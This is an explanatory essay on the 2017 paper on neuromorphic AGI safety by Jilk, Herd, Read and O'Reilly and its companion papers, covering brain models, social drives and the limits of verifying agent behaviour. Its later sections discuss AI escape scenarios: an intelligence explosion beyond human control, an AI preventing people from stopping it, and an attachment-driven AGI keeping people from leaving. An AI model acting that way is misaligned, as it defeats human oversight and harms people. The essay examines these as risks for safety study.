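# The 2017 paper by Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly on the safety of brain-like AGI

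## The authors and the brain models they worked with

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly published "Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety" in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that if engineers build an artificial general intelligence by imitating "the essential computations of human cognition", human psychology is an appropriate guide to its behaviour, and a crucial one for its safety. They also offer "initial ideas" for making such a system safer, chiefly that giving it basic social drives might make it more capable and better disposed towards people.

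Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system with the broad range of cognitive abilities that humans have. In the paper, "neuromorphic AGI" means an AGI that imitates the way human cognition works. Elsewhere, "neuromorphic" often refers to brain-like computer chips, which are not the subject here. Steven Byrnes, who later wrote about the same problem, uses the clearer phrase "brain-like AGI". Neuromorphic AGI also differs from whole brain emulation, which is a detailed software copy of one particular person's brain. An emulation would start with that person's memories and character, while a neuromorphic AGI would have to acquire its own.

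Anthropomorphic reasoning is predicting or explaining a system's behaviour from what psychologists know of human minds. A basic drive is a built-in source of motivation, such as hunger, curiosity or the wish for company, that exists before the system learns any concepts. A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what happens and so determines what the system learns to pursue. An animal's drives and reward function are closely tied, since food scores highly only because the animal has a drive to eat.

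The four authors use "neuromorphic" very broadly. In their first endnote, they report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom regarded Google DeepMind as the leader in the race to AGI, and add that DeepMind works mainly with "neuromorphic deep learning methods". This is a generous use of the word, since O'Reilly's own account of brain modelling places the standard deep learning network, trained by sending error signals backwards through its layers, rather far from the known biology. The broad usage matters because the case for reasoning from human psychology is presumably only as strong as a system's resemblance to the brain, and a system can have the brain's layered networks without its motives.

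*Neuromorphic AI*, a short entry on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, describes brain-like AI as less safe than either a brain emulation or a cleaner design built from scratch. According to the entry, brain-like AI lacks both an emulation's faithful copy of human values and the theoretical guarantees that the cleaner design might allow. The entry describes builders who copy the brain without understanding much of what they copy. O'Reilly and the others had spent years trying to understand what they copied, so their models are worth describing before their argument.

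### Four authors and two architectures

O'Reilly was a professor of psychology and neuroscience at the University of Colorado Boulder from 2008 to 2019, according to O'Reilly's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Of O'Reilly's work, the 2017 paper relies most on Leabra (pronounced "Libra"), which began in the 1990s as a learning rule for simulated neurons and grew into a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a theory of how all of cognition works, detailed enough to run as a computer program.

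Herd worked with O'Reilly at Boulder and helped write the main summary of Leabra. Herd's own subject was complex thought. In *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing*, Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2013) asked how the brain chooses the next mental step in a problem that needs many, a question they thought the field had neglected. Herd later moved into AI alignment research. Read, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, models motivation and personality with neural networks. In these models, lasting differences between people come from how strongly their approach and avoidance systems respond. The 2017 reference list contains none of Read's papers, but a good part of it comes from Read's side of psychology, including work on attachment theory, the psychology of goals, and a handbook of human motivation.

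Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues disclosed in *SAL* (2008) that Jilk was chief executive of eCortex, a Boulder company that hoped to commercialise brain-modelling technology, and that O'Reilly was its chief scientist. Two of the 2017 paper's four authors therefore had a financial interest in brain-like design, at least in 2008.

SAL stands for "Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra". The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R, which works mostly with symbols. It stores facts as discrete chunks and acts by if-then rules. Leabra works with simulated neurons. When the two teams began to collaborate in 2006, they were surprised to find that they had arrived at much the same plan of the brain, with a central role for the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. This agreement is some evidence that the plan is not arbitrary,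 though the two theories were not fully independent, since ACT-R's designers had also been using brain imaging to guide their work.

To build the first SAL program, the team took an ACT-R model that could navigate and replaced its visual module with a Leabra network that could recognise objects from raw images. The program controlled a character in the video game *Unreal Tournament*. When an operator typed "find armor", the character went from room to room, looked at each object, recognised the armour and picked it up. Neither architecture could have done this alone, because ACT-R could not interpret the images and no Leabra model had yet organised several minutes of purposeful behaviour. But the programmers had supplied the objects' locations in advance and matched images to symbols themselves. Jilk and colleagues also conceded that neither theory explained how symbols arise in a brain.

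### How Leabra divides the work

O'Reilly, Hazy and Herd (2015), in *The Leabra Cognitive Architecture*, set out the theory as twenty principles. One is that biology matters, because the brain is the only working example of what they want to explain. But another is that a modeller should keep only as much biological detail as the function requires, since a copy of every detail would be as hard to understand as the brain itself. Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly (2017) mean roughly this by imitating the "essential" computations.

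Leabra is built on networks of simulated neurons that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Some of this learning is associative, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Most of it is error-driven. The network forms an expectation, and once the actual outcome arrives, the connections change so that the network is more likely to expect that outcome next time and less likely to repeat the mistaken expectation.

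The posterior cortex, the rear part of the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. In the model, roughly 15 to 25 per cent of its neurons are active at once, so the patterns for different experiences overlap. This lets the network pick up what many experiences have in common, which suits perception and general knowledge. One Leabra vision model, on which Herd and Jilk also worked, learned to recognise 100 categories of object and correctly classified more than 90 per cent of new examples.

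However, if two memories share neurons and connections, learning the second can damage the first. This is a serious problem for anything that has to be learned in one go, such as where the car is parked today. In Leabra, this kind of learning is handled by the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe where far fewer neurons are active at a time. If each neuron has a 1 per cent chance of taking part in any given memory, the chance that it takes part in two unrelated memories is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. At 20 per cent, which is in the cortical range, the chance is one in twenty-five. The hippocampus can therefore store a single episode quickly without overwriting others, but the lack of overlap also makes it poor at drawing general lessons from them. No single level of activity works well for both tasks, which O'Reilly and colleagues take to be why the brain has two systems.

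The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a third way of keeping information, which is that its neurons continue firing. A pattern of firing can change much faster than connections can, and while it lasts it influences the rest of the brain, for instance by directing attention to whatever matters for the present task. Here too there is a trade-off, because tuning a network to resist distraction makes it slower to update, and vice versa. Someone adding a column of figures must hold on to the running total despite a remark from across the room, but must also replace it as soon as they add the next figure.

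In Leabra, the basal ganglia operate a gate that controls when the prefrontal cortex updates its contents. The prefrontal cortex takes in new content when a set of basal ganglia neurons called the "Go" pathway fires, and keeps what it has when the opposing "NoGo" pathway prevails. On this account, thinking is a long series of selections in which the basal ganglia determine what the prefrontal cortex holds, those contents steer the posterior cortex, and the hippocampus supplies relevant memories.

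Most published Leabra models dealt with one component at a time rather than a whole mind. The most complete one, a model of how people make sense of scattered evidence, completed a series of tasks that take a person about an hour, though its builders at first needed extra "scaffolding" to keep it on track.

### How a cue acquires value

The gate has to learn when to open, which requires a signal of whether opening or staying closed led to a good result. In Leabra, this signal comes from dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release across much of the brain.

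The evidence comes from well-known recordings in animals. At first, an animal's dopamine neurons fire a burst when it receives an unexpected reward. If a tone reliably comes before the reward, then after training the neurons fire at the tone and no longer at the reward. If the experimenter plays the tone but withholds the reward, the neurons' firing drops below its normal level around when the reward was due. The neurons seem to signal the difference between the reward the animal receives and the reward it expected.

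LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter from a textbook that O'Reilly wrote with Yuko Munakata and others, gives the simplest formula for this:

$$\delta = r - \hat{r}, \qquad \hat{r} = \sum x w$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction error, $r$ is the reward received and $\hat{r}$ is the reward expected. For each cue, $x$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if absent, and $w$ is the value the cue has acquired so far. After each trial, the value of every cue that was present changes in proportion to $\delta$.

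In one example, a tone starts with a value of 0, the reward is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each trial corrects half the error. The experimenter withholds the reward on the fourth trial.

| Trial | Reward expected | Reward received | Prediction error | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

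The tone now has value to the learner, although nobody defined it as good. Learning also slows as the prediction improves. If a light were now added to a tone that already predicted the reward perfectly, the error would be zero and the light would gain no value. A cue gains value only by adding to the prediction of reward.

The formula is a simplification that leaves out time. It explains why the burst at the reward fades and why a missing reward causes a dip, but not why the neurons come to fire at the tone, before any reward has arrived. The standard remedy is temporal-difference learning, which adds expected future reward to the reward received now and passes value back from each moment to the one before.

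O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues proposed an alternative in *PVLV* (2007). Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly worked out its biology in *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* (2010), the version that the 2017 paper cites. PVLV stands for "primary value, learned value", and it splits the job between two systems. The primary-value system deals with the reward itself and follows the simple formula above. The hypothalamus signals food or water, and cells in the ventral striatum (part of the basal ganglia) learn to cancel that signal once the reward is expected. The learned-value system, mainly in the amygdala, deals with cues and makes the dopamine neurons fire when the tone sounds.

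The learned-value system can respond at any time, but it learns only when a reward arrives or is due. If it learned continuously, the lack of reward in the seconds between tone and reward would make it unlearn the tone's value. The burst at the tone also doesn't train the learned-value system that caused it. If it did, the burst would keep reinforcing the tone's value indefinitely, even after the rewards had stopped.

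The authors preferred this arrangement for a practical reason. Temporal-difference learning relies on a dependable chain of events between cue and reward, and the random sequences and variable delays in their memory tasks seemed to break that chain. PVLV needs only some trace of the cue to be active when the reward comes, and the prefrontal cortex can supply one. Its weak point is timing, because the brain needs some kind of clock to cancel a burst at the right moment, and Hazy and colleagues could only suggest the cerebellum as a candidate. *Timing and expectation of reward*, which presents a competing model of the same circuits, objects that PVLV gives no details of how such a clock would adjust to different delays.

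These disputes are more about the mechanism than the basic idea. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) still describe reward prediction as a prominent account of this kind of learning, though they argue that dopamine also affects behaviour directly.

### Why such a system needs drives

In all of these formulas, $r$ comes from outside the learning process. Learning can spread value from food to a tone, but it cannot make food valuable in the first place, so whoever builds the system has to decide what counts as reward. In PVLV, value also does not spread very far. The learned-value system cannot by itself give value to a cue that only predicts another cue. A second region of the amygdala seems to make that one further step possible, but according to LibreTexts there is hardly any evidence of conditioning beyond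 it. It is hard to see how a system whose only drives are hunger and thirst could develop an interest in mathematics this way.

The modellers had also run into the problem in practice. Leabra's gating system lacked a proper motivation system, the mechanisms by which an agent judges how well an action or line of thought serves its goals. It would settle on actions that brought mediocre rewards and keep choosing them instead of exploring, even though it was making no progress. O'Reilly and colleagues concluded that it needed something like frustration with what it was doing and curiosity about what it had not tried. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly had already taken a small step in this direction by adding a "novelty" component to PVLV, which encourages exploration by making unfamiliar things trigger dopamine.

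The last of the twenty principles is that motivation must have a fixed anchor. Without one, the flexible, learned motives of the higher brain areas could drift into something harmful to the person, so people must not be able to become happy just by deciding to be. The chapter suggests that much of this anchor in humans comes from social life. Following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, it credits much of the power of human thought to strong social motives, and notes that food and money can't explain why anyone becomes a starving artist or a graduate student. It lists the desire to share knowledge, the desire to show off, and the tendency to divide people into in-groups we love and out-groups we hate.

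The 2017 proposal for social drives starts from this passage, which is the least developed part of the theory. By 2015 Leabra had a strong model of dopamine and early versions of some of the other motivational areas, but its account of social motives was only a paragraph of argument. According to the chapter, much about them "remains to be understood".

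## The 2017 argument: human psychology as a guide to brain-like AGI

The social motives that got one paragraph in the 2015 account of Leabra are at the centre of the 2017 paper. Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly reach them through a series of claims, and a reader could accept the earlier ones while rejecting the later ones:

1. One possible route to AGI is to imitate the essential computations of human cognition.
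2. What psychologists know about people is good evidence about a system of this kind, though not about AGIs of other designs.
3. Nobody is likely to prove that any type of AGI is safe, so the lack of a proof is no special mark against a brain-like one.
4. Builders of a brain-like AGI could use existing knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and to plan the system's training.
5. Drives that promote social interaction may be essential for such a system to develop its cognitive abilities, and may also favour outcomes that are good for people.

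The authors call the brain-like route only "one candidate approach". Herd and Jilk, who had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the risks of advanced technology, did have a practical reason to take it seriously. According to the institute's *AI Safety Research*, they had concluded that scientists understand the mammalian motivation system relatively well, which made it plausible that someone would base an AGI on it. Most safety research at the time instead assumed a system that works to maximise a single explicit goal.

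### From shared mechanisms to shared behaviour

Writers on AI risk often warn against anthropomorphic reasoning. A common reason, given by Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, is that evolution shaped animals through a struggle to survive and reproduce, while AI systems have no such history. Someone could build an AI that resembles us, but a capable AI won't necessarily do so. For example, a person may sulk after losing at chess, but a chess program has no emotions that would make it sulk. Drexler adds that even the "rational agent" of economics and AI theory is an anthropomorphic model, because its inventors were idealising human decision-makers. So researchers who avoid comparisons with human psychology haven't necessarily avoided anthropomorphism.

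The four authors accept the warning for other designs but make an exception for neuromorphic AGI, which seems reasonable within limits. A mechanism that produces some behaviour in one system is likely to produce it in another. An AGI with Leabra's division between a slow-learning cortex and a fast-learning hippocampus would probably remember single events quickly and be slow to draw general lessons from them, as people are. An AGI that learned from reward in the way dopamine neurons seem to support would probably come to value things that merely predict reward, as people come to value money.

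But this reasoning only covers the parts of human psychology that the builders reproduce. We can't predict from the hippocampus example whether the system would hold a grudge or feel guilty after lying. To predict that from human psychology, we would need a system that copies whatever produces grudges and guilt in people, and Leabra had no such component. A partial copy might also behave unlike any human, since psychologists have never studied a person with ordinary intelligence, no fear of death and no interest in company.

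The argument depends heavily on what "essential" means. Engineers who want a capable system will copy whatever seems essential to intelligence, and may well leave out whatever seems essential only to decency. Human psychology would then be a fair guide to how the system learns but a poor guide to its motives, which matter more for safety. The claim about social drives is important to the rest of the argument because, if a brain-like system cannot become intelligent without them, its builders must include them, and human psychology becomes relevant to the system's motives too.

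Even a faithful copy of human motives would operate in unfamiliar conditions. In the later essay *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, which defends a bolder version of the argument, Jilk notes that a human-like AGI would still have the usual advantages of software. It could copy itself, keep backups, send itself elsewhere at the speed of light, and survive on very little. Good human behaviour develops among people who are roughly equal in power, can punish each other and have only one life. It is unclear how much of that behaviour would persist without those constraints, and there are no human cases to check.

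In their second endnote, the authors clarify what kind of human-likeness they have in mind. They use words such as "concept" and "proposition" mainly as cognitive psychologists do, rather than as logicians do. To a psychologist, a concept is typically learned from experience and has fuzzy boundaries, and some examples fit it better than others. If an AGI's concept of "harm" is like this, its builders cannot write down an exact definition and derive the system's behaviour from it, but they can use what psychologists know about how children acquire such concepts.

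### The charge that brain-like AGI is the most dangerous kind

Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, both gave reasons to think brain-based routes to AGI would be less safe than others. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AGI might be the worst option.

Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives much the same account of Bostrom's reasoning as the LessWrong entry, but puts more weight on messiness. On this account, a brain-like design would be messier than one built from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen set of values. An emulation might be even messier, but if the person scanned was compassionate, it would at least share that compassion, which neuromorphic AGI would lack.

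Bostrom was not especially confident in emulations either. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists three possible reasons to think emulations are safer than other AI, and doubts about each. How far does each reason extend to a neuromorphic AGI?

One reason is that we understand how human minds perform. Bostrom questioned this reason because we know much less about how a *modified* emulation would behave, and because designers can deliberately make an artificial system easy to understand. His doubt applies more strongly to a neuromorphic AGI, which is in effect a heavily modified human mind. Jilk et al. would presumably answer that some relevant knowledge is better than none.

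Another reason is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom replied that preserving those values might require a more exact copy than making an economically useful worker would, and that humans are often not very nice. The difficulty is greater for neuromorphic AGI, because it copies no particular person. It may lack the safeguards that an exact copy of a brain would preserve, such as a settled conscience or a habit of restraint.

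The remaining reason is that emulations might lead to a slower transition to superintelligence, giving people more time to react. According to the summary, it isn't clear why the transition would be slower. Eth thinks the brain's messy design would make rapid self-improvement difficult. If so, neuromorphic AGI might share some of this benefit, although its builders would be freer to redesign the awkward parts.

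Research towards emulation also produces knowledge about the brain that someone could use to build a neuromorphic AGI before anyone completes an emulation. For this reason, Bostrom suggested that it might be better to promote AGI designed from scratch, even if emulation would be the safest to achieve first. Eth favours emulation, but only if researchers can speed it up more than they speed up the neuromorphic route.

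Eth draws the relationship between an AGI's similarity to the human brain and its expected safety as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as similarity increases, because the system gets messier and harder to align, and neuromorphic AGI is in this low part of the curve. Safety then rises steeply as the system gets close to an exact copy, because human values come with the design.

Whether safety dips depends on how early the benefit of human values appears as an AI becomes more like the brain. Eth's curve has no numbers, so the ones below are invented for illustration. Let $s$ be similarity to the brain, from 0 to 1, and suppose safety is the sum of ease of alignment, $1 - s$, and the benefit of human values, which reaches 1.5 for a perfect copy. This benefit is $1.5s^4$ in the "late" case, where most of it comes near $s = 1$, and $1.5s$ in the "steady" case.

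| Similarity | Ease of alignment | Benefit of values, late | Total safety, late | Benefit of values, steady | Total safety, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every step towards the brain is an improvement in the steady case, but in the late case a half-copied brain is much worse than either extreme. The 2017 proposal can be read as a bet that a few well-chosen drives would bring much of the benefit early. Similarity to the brain isn't really a single quantity, though. A system that copies the brain's social drives and little else might be safer than one that copies nearly everything except them, even though the second would be further along Eth's scale.

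### The authors' reply

In their 2017 paper, Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly reply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky that it will probably be hard to prove properties of any type of AGI, a position Jilk had defended separately in 2016. A cleanly designed AGI would have a decisive advantage if its designers could prove that it would behave safely. If nobody can prove safety, builders of neuromorphic AGI give up less than Bostrom supposed by choosing a messy design, and they gain a large body of knowledge about how similar minds develop and go wrong.

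Jilk later called this a "devil you know" strategy. On Jilk's account, *Superintelligence* was written when researchers still hoped to verify that an AI was safe. Once they give up on certainty, an approach that draws on long experience has an advantage. People have been raising children for millennia and studying them scientifically for about a century, but they have no such experience with an alien kind of mind.

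This answers one half of the charge well. But it shows only that no design can have a complete proof of safety, and builders may still be able to establish more about some designs than others. For instance, a guarantee that a system will never take a particular dangerous action would be valuable even if nobody could prove the system safe overall. It is still unclear whether mathematical work on cleaner designs will ever justify more confidence than people could reasonably place in a brain-like one.

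The reply also doesn't address the other half of the charge, the missing human values. Familiarity could even be a disadvantage here, because people know from long experience what humans do with unchecked power. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a companion chapter, the same four authors are more hopeful. They suggest that most humans are "(arguably)" benevolent enough that, with nearly unlimited power, they would greatly improve other people's material well-being and prevent disasters such as nuclear war. Bostrom's remark that humans are often not very nice suggests the opposite, and neither side offers much evidence about people with that much power. The hopeful view is also about whole humans, so applying it to a neuromorphic AGI requires a way to get something like human benevolence into a system that starts without any.

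### Why social drives might be needed for intelligence

The authors explore the idea that drives promoting social interaction "may be essential to the development of cognitive capabilities". They word this cautiously and support it mostly with research on human children, of which they cite a fairly wide range.

John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, argued that infants have a built-in tendency to stay close to a caregiver. They cry, cling and follow for the sake of closeness itself, not only because the caregiver feeds them. A child who is confident of the caregiver's support is also freer to explore. The authors also cite an experiment by Valenza and colleagues (1996), which found that newborns prefer to look at face-like patterns. Newborns have had almost no time to learn that faces are useful, so the preference is a plausible example of a drive that comes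 before concepts.

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, gave a reason why such closeness might matter for thinking. He argued that children first use language with other people, then talk aloud to themselves while working on a problem, and eventually do the talking silently, so that an ability two people used together becomes one a person can use alone. Michael Tomasello, whose work had already influenced the 2015 account of Leabra, makes the related argument that human thinking took its distinctive form because our ancestors had to coordinate, which meant forming joint goals and seeing situations from each other's point of view.

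Daphne Bugental divides social life into several domains, each with its own rules, including a child's attachment to a parent, hierarchy and power, group membership, exchanges between equals, and mating. If Bugental is right, there is no single "social drive" for an engineer to install, and someone has to choose which domains to include.

Designers could make a smile or a friendly voice rewarding to a system like Leabra before it knows what smiling means. Through the learning rule described earlier, whatever reliably comes before a smile might then acquire value too, such as answering when spoken to or looking where someone points. The system might therefore seek out people and stay with them, and so receive far more language, demonstration and correction than if its only reward were for keeping its battery charged. Children get much of their education this way, without anyone rewarding each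 word they learn.

Curiosity could serve some of the same purposes, and the paper's references include several studies of it. George Loewenstein describes curiosity as a response to noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. A curious system would explore without needing anyone's approval. The concern is that it might find people interesting only while they were informative.

The research on children makes a decent case that social drives are important for *human* development, but a weaker case that machines need them. Perhaps children need a wish for company because they have to learn from the people around them, while a machine could receive the same material directly. Language models have learned a great deal from human writing without a built-in wish for company. They are not brain-like in the relevant sense, so they don't refute a claim about neuromorphic AGI, but they do show that a system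 can absorb a lot of human culture without such a drive. Steven Byrnes, in the third part of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, lists curiosity among the things that are plausibly essential for general intelligence and puts a drive to be kind to one's friends in a separate category. If this division is right, builders could leave out kindness and still get a capable system.

Even if the authors are right about development, a system may stop needing some drives once it has grown up. A builder might use social drives to educate an AGI and then weaken them once it could learn on its own, and the argument from capability would give no reason to keep them.

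### From wanting company to being good to people

The authors also suggest that social drives could serve as "a focal point for human-friendly outcomes". A system that values its relationships with people has something to lose by harming them and a reason to pay attention to what they approve of. Over time it might adopt their standards as its own, as children do.

The psychology studies cited in the paper give some support to this, but also some reasons to worry. Michaelson and Munakata (2016) found that preschoolers' willingness to wait for a better reward depended partly on how they had seen an adult treat someone else. A socially motivated AGI might also draw on how people treat others when deciding how to act. But Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) found that children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable doll tended to imitate the attack, and an AGI that learns from people could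 likewise pick up harmful behavior from them.

It also matters which social drive the system has. Attachment is a desire to receive care and closeness, while caregiving is a desire to provide them. Attachment researchers such as Mikulincer and Shaver, whom the authors cite, treat the two as separate systems. An AGI with a strong need for attachment might be clingy or jealous, and could satisfy the need by making sure people never leave. Caregiving is closer to what a safety researcher would want, although parents can also be overbearing. Drives for status and group loyalty are also social, but they motivate a good deal of human cruelty.

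The proposal therefore depends heavily on upbringing, which the planned training programme is meant to provide. Jilk goes furthest on this point in a later essay, which calls for an AGI to be "educated and reared much like a human child" in a caring environment, so that it comes to see itself as continuous with humanity. Jilk admits that the AGI might absorb our shortcomings too, and that its makers could no more know its eventual goals than parents can know what their children will want as adults. Jilk considers this acceptable and even desirable, since a person with one simple goal and no competing concerns resembles a sociopath. Many safety researchers would see it as a decisive objection, because a wayward AGI, unlike a wayward child, could threaten human survival. Jilk's co-authors may not agree with all of this. Jilk thanks Herd for contributing to the essay's ideas, but notes that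 Herd disagrees on numerous points.

The website Hugging Face has an unsigned summary of the paper, also titled *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. It attributes two more specific ideas to the authors. The first is to include caregiving among the drives, and the second is satiation, meaning that a reward shrinks once the system has had enough of it, as food becomes less rewarding after a meal. The summary's origin is unclear, so it is weak evidence for what the authors proposed.

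### Does this conflict with the orthogonality thesis?

According to the same summary, the authors dispute the orthogonality thesis, the claim, best known in Bostrom's formulation, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, a superintelligent machine could care only about counting grains of sand. The thesis matters for AI safety because, if it is true, we can't count on a system becoming kind simply because it is intelligent enough.

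A claim that intelligence depends on social drives can be reconciled with the orthogonality thesis, though the two seem to conflict. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, part of which is that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals *can exist*. One of Armstrong's examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that requires too much computation to run on any real computer. Armstrong also argues that superintelligent agents with such goals are physically possible. None of this requires every method of building an intelligent system to work equally well with every goal. A brilliant machine that cares only about sand could be possible even if nobody could produce one by imitating the human brain.

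A shared set of drives would also not narrow the range of goals very much. Nearly all humans have some wish for company, yet nurses, hermits and dictators pursue very different goals. Even if every neuromorphic AGI had to start with social drives, its builders would still have to find out what goals it was developing.

The paper reports no experiment on any of this. Herd and Jilk's $98,400 grant was for testing whether a model of brain-style motivation behaved stably as it learned in a very simple simulated environment. The Future of Life Institute's progress report describes a first year of theoretical work, with the computer tests still to come. The planned model could not perform useful tasks, and the project description does not mention raising it among people or comparing versions with and without social drives.

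## The companion papers: unprovable safety and changing goals

The 2017 argument depends on the claim that nobody is likely to prove any type of AGI safe, which Jilk had already argued in full in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016). The 2016 paper is partly a complaint about the "language of certainty", such as "guarantee", "ensure" and "prove", that Jilk found in the work of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others. Jilk disclosed a continuing minority share in eCortex, and so still had a financial interest in brain-like design at the time.

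Jilk's agent works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and then perceives something. A history is the complete record of its actions and perceptions so far, and a behavioural standard is a set $G$ of histories that count as Good. The agent's policy $P$ takes a history and gives the next action. The agent meets the standard if, from any Good history $h$, its action keeps the history Good whatever it perceives next:

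$$(h, P(h), x) \in G \quad \text{for every } h \in G \text{ and every perception } x$$

Jilk doesn't specify what belongs in $G$, so the result covers almost any code of conduct. The standard only has to forbid something and always leave the agent a permitted action. (Strictly, the proof needs an action that is safe whatever the agent perceives next, which Jilk's definition does not quite require, but this is easy to repair.)

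The theorem is that no computer program can correctly determine for every possible agent whether it meets the standard. Jilk derives this from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It rules out any general procedure for answering a question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for every program.

For example, an agent could run one step of some program $Q$ per cycle, behave perfectly while $Q$ is running, and do something forbidden as soon as $Q$ finishes. This agent meets the standard only if $Q$ never finishes. A program that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because $Q$ could still finish after a million cycles of good behaviour.

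Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every possible state, though a memory of just one million bits has $2^{1,000,000}$ of them. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue against this objection that the checker would need a much bigger computer than the one it was checking, and that something would then have to check that computer too.

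### What builders can still prove

The theorem is about *arbitrary* agents, but builders can choose which agents to build. An agent that never does anything obviously meets most standards. Jilk accepts that people could prove things about more useful agents by hand, but they would need a new proof for every revision of the code. This is hardest for a system that learns, since the proof has to cover every history it might learn from. That is a difficulty for the 2017 argument, because a brain-like AGI would learn nearly everything it knows, and its builders would probably have to give up more of these proofs than the builders of a simpler system would.

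Jilk's more practical suggestion is a "deontological governor", a separate filter between the agent and its motors or other outputs. The filter checks each proposed action against the rules and replaces any that break them. Builders could verify this small program once, and the proof would still hold as the agent learned. Melo and colleagues propose something similar for any system that always finishes its computation. In a simple case, a function that squeezes a network's output into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, whatever the network has learned. But a filter against harm must be able to recognise harm, and Melo and colleagues agree that this is the main difficulty.

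If the agent can build other agents, the filter would also have to decide whether each new agent will behave well, which no program can do in general. Builders could require every new agent to carry the same filter, but this would limit what kinds of agents could be built.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the result to systems that modify themselves. Even if someone certifies a system as safe today, no general procedure can determine whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Appointing a second AGI as supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor is just as hard to certify. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can be given a lasting safety certificate. This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of "general", which requires that an AGI be free to change itself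 in open-ended ways. A builder could instead permit only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita would consider such a system less general, but the added safety might be worth that loss.

Jilk also separates an agent's intentions from its actions, and its actions from their consequences. Suppose a system has the rule "never kill a human". If the rule comes with a list of forbidden methods, the list will be incomplete. If it instead forbids causing a death, someone has to define "cause". Even an agent that follows all its rules can bring about a disaster that nobody foresaw, because predicting consequences takes a good model of physics and people.

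Jilk uses this point against researchers who prove results about a tidy reasoning module inside a larger system. It also applies to the 2017 proposal, because an AGI with a drive to care about people would at most have good intentions and could still misjudge what would be good for them.

### Would a superintelligence question its own values?

In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves itself or builds a more capable successor, the result does the same, and the process continues beyond human control. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) argues that an AI could sustain this process only if it had something that works much like the human faculty of concepts and language. This faculty links words in both directions to rich, overlapping traces of experience. Walking past a bank might bring to mind the word "mortgage" and then a worry about the next payment, or bring back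 the smell of an old marble lobby. The AI could also have other ways of thinking, and it need not be brain-like.

Jilk's first reason is that an AI that builds its own successors needs to know a great deal about physics, materials and manufacturing, and people have recorded most of this knowledge in words and diagrams. Without the faculty, the AI would have to rediscover much of it by experiment. The second reason is that the AI would have to prevent people from stopping it, which requires understanding how they plan and deceive. During the Second World War, for instance, the Allies hid the fact that they had broken the German Enigma code, and an AI that only tracked patterns in people's behaviour might fall for a similar trick. Jilk allows that an AI with a lucky design might find a shortcut to the technical knowledge, but such an AI would know less about people and be easier to outwit.

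This argument is fairly convincing, though less useful as a warning than it was in 2017. Jilk expected the faculty to require scientific breakthroughs and thought progress towards it would signal that superintelligence was near. Language models have since learned, mostly from text, to use much of recorded human knowledge. Either they already have much of the faculty, or an AI can use human knowledge with less experience of the world than Jilk supposed.

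The subsidiary claim about values matters more for built-in drives. Each successor is a new program, so by Rice's theorem the AI has no general way to verify that the successor will share its purposes. For example, if the AI enlarges its own neural network, nobody knows the right starting strengths for the new connections, and its behaviour may change unpredictably. The AI has to decide how much change to risk. Jilk argues that it cannot use its purposes to decide this, because any purpose it relied on would itself be one of those in question. It would have to think beyond them, and might even "oppose some of its basic drives, just as we humans do".

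The last step seems weak. An agent that values one thing ten times as much as another already has a reason to protect the more valuable one first. And doubting whether a successor will share a purpose is different from doubting whether the purpose is worth having. Humans also often question their values because those values conflict. A brain-like AGI with several drives would have many such conflicts, so Jilk's conclusion may be right about that kind of system even if the argument for it is wrong.

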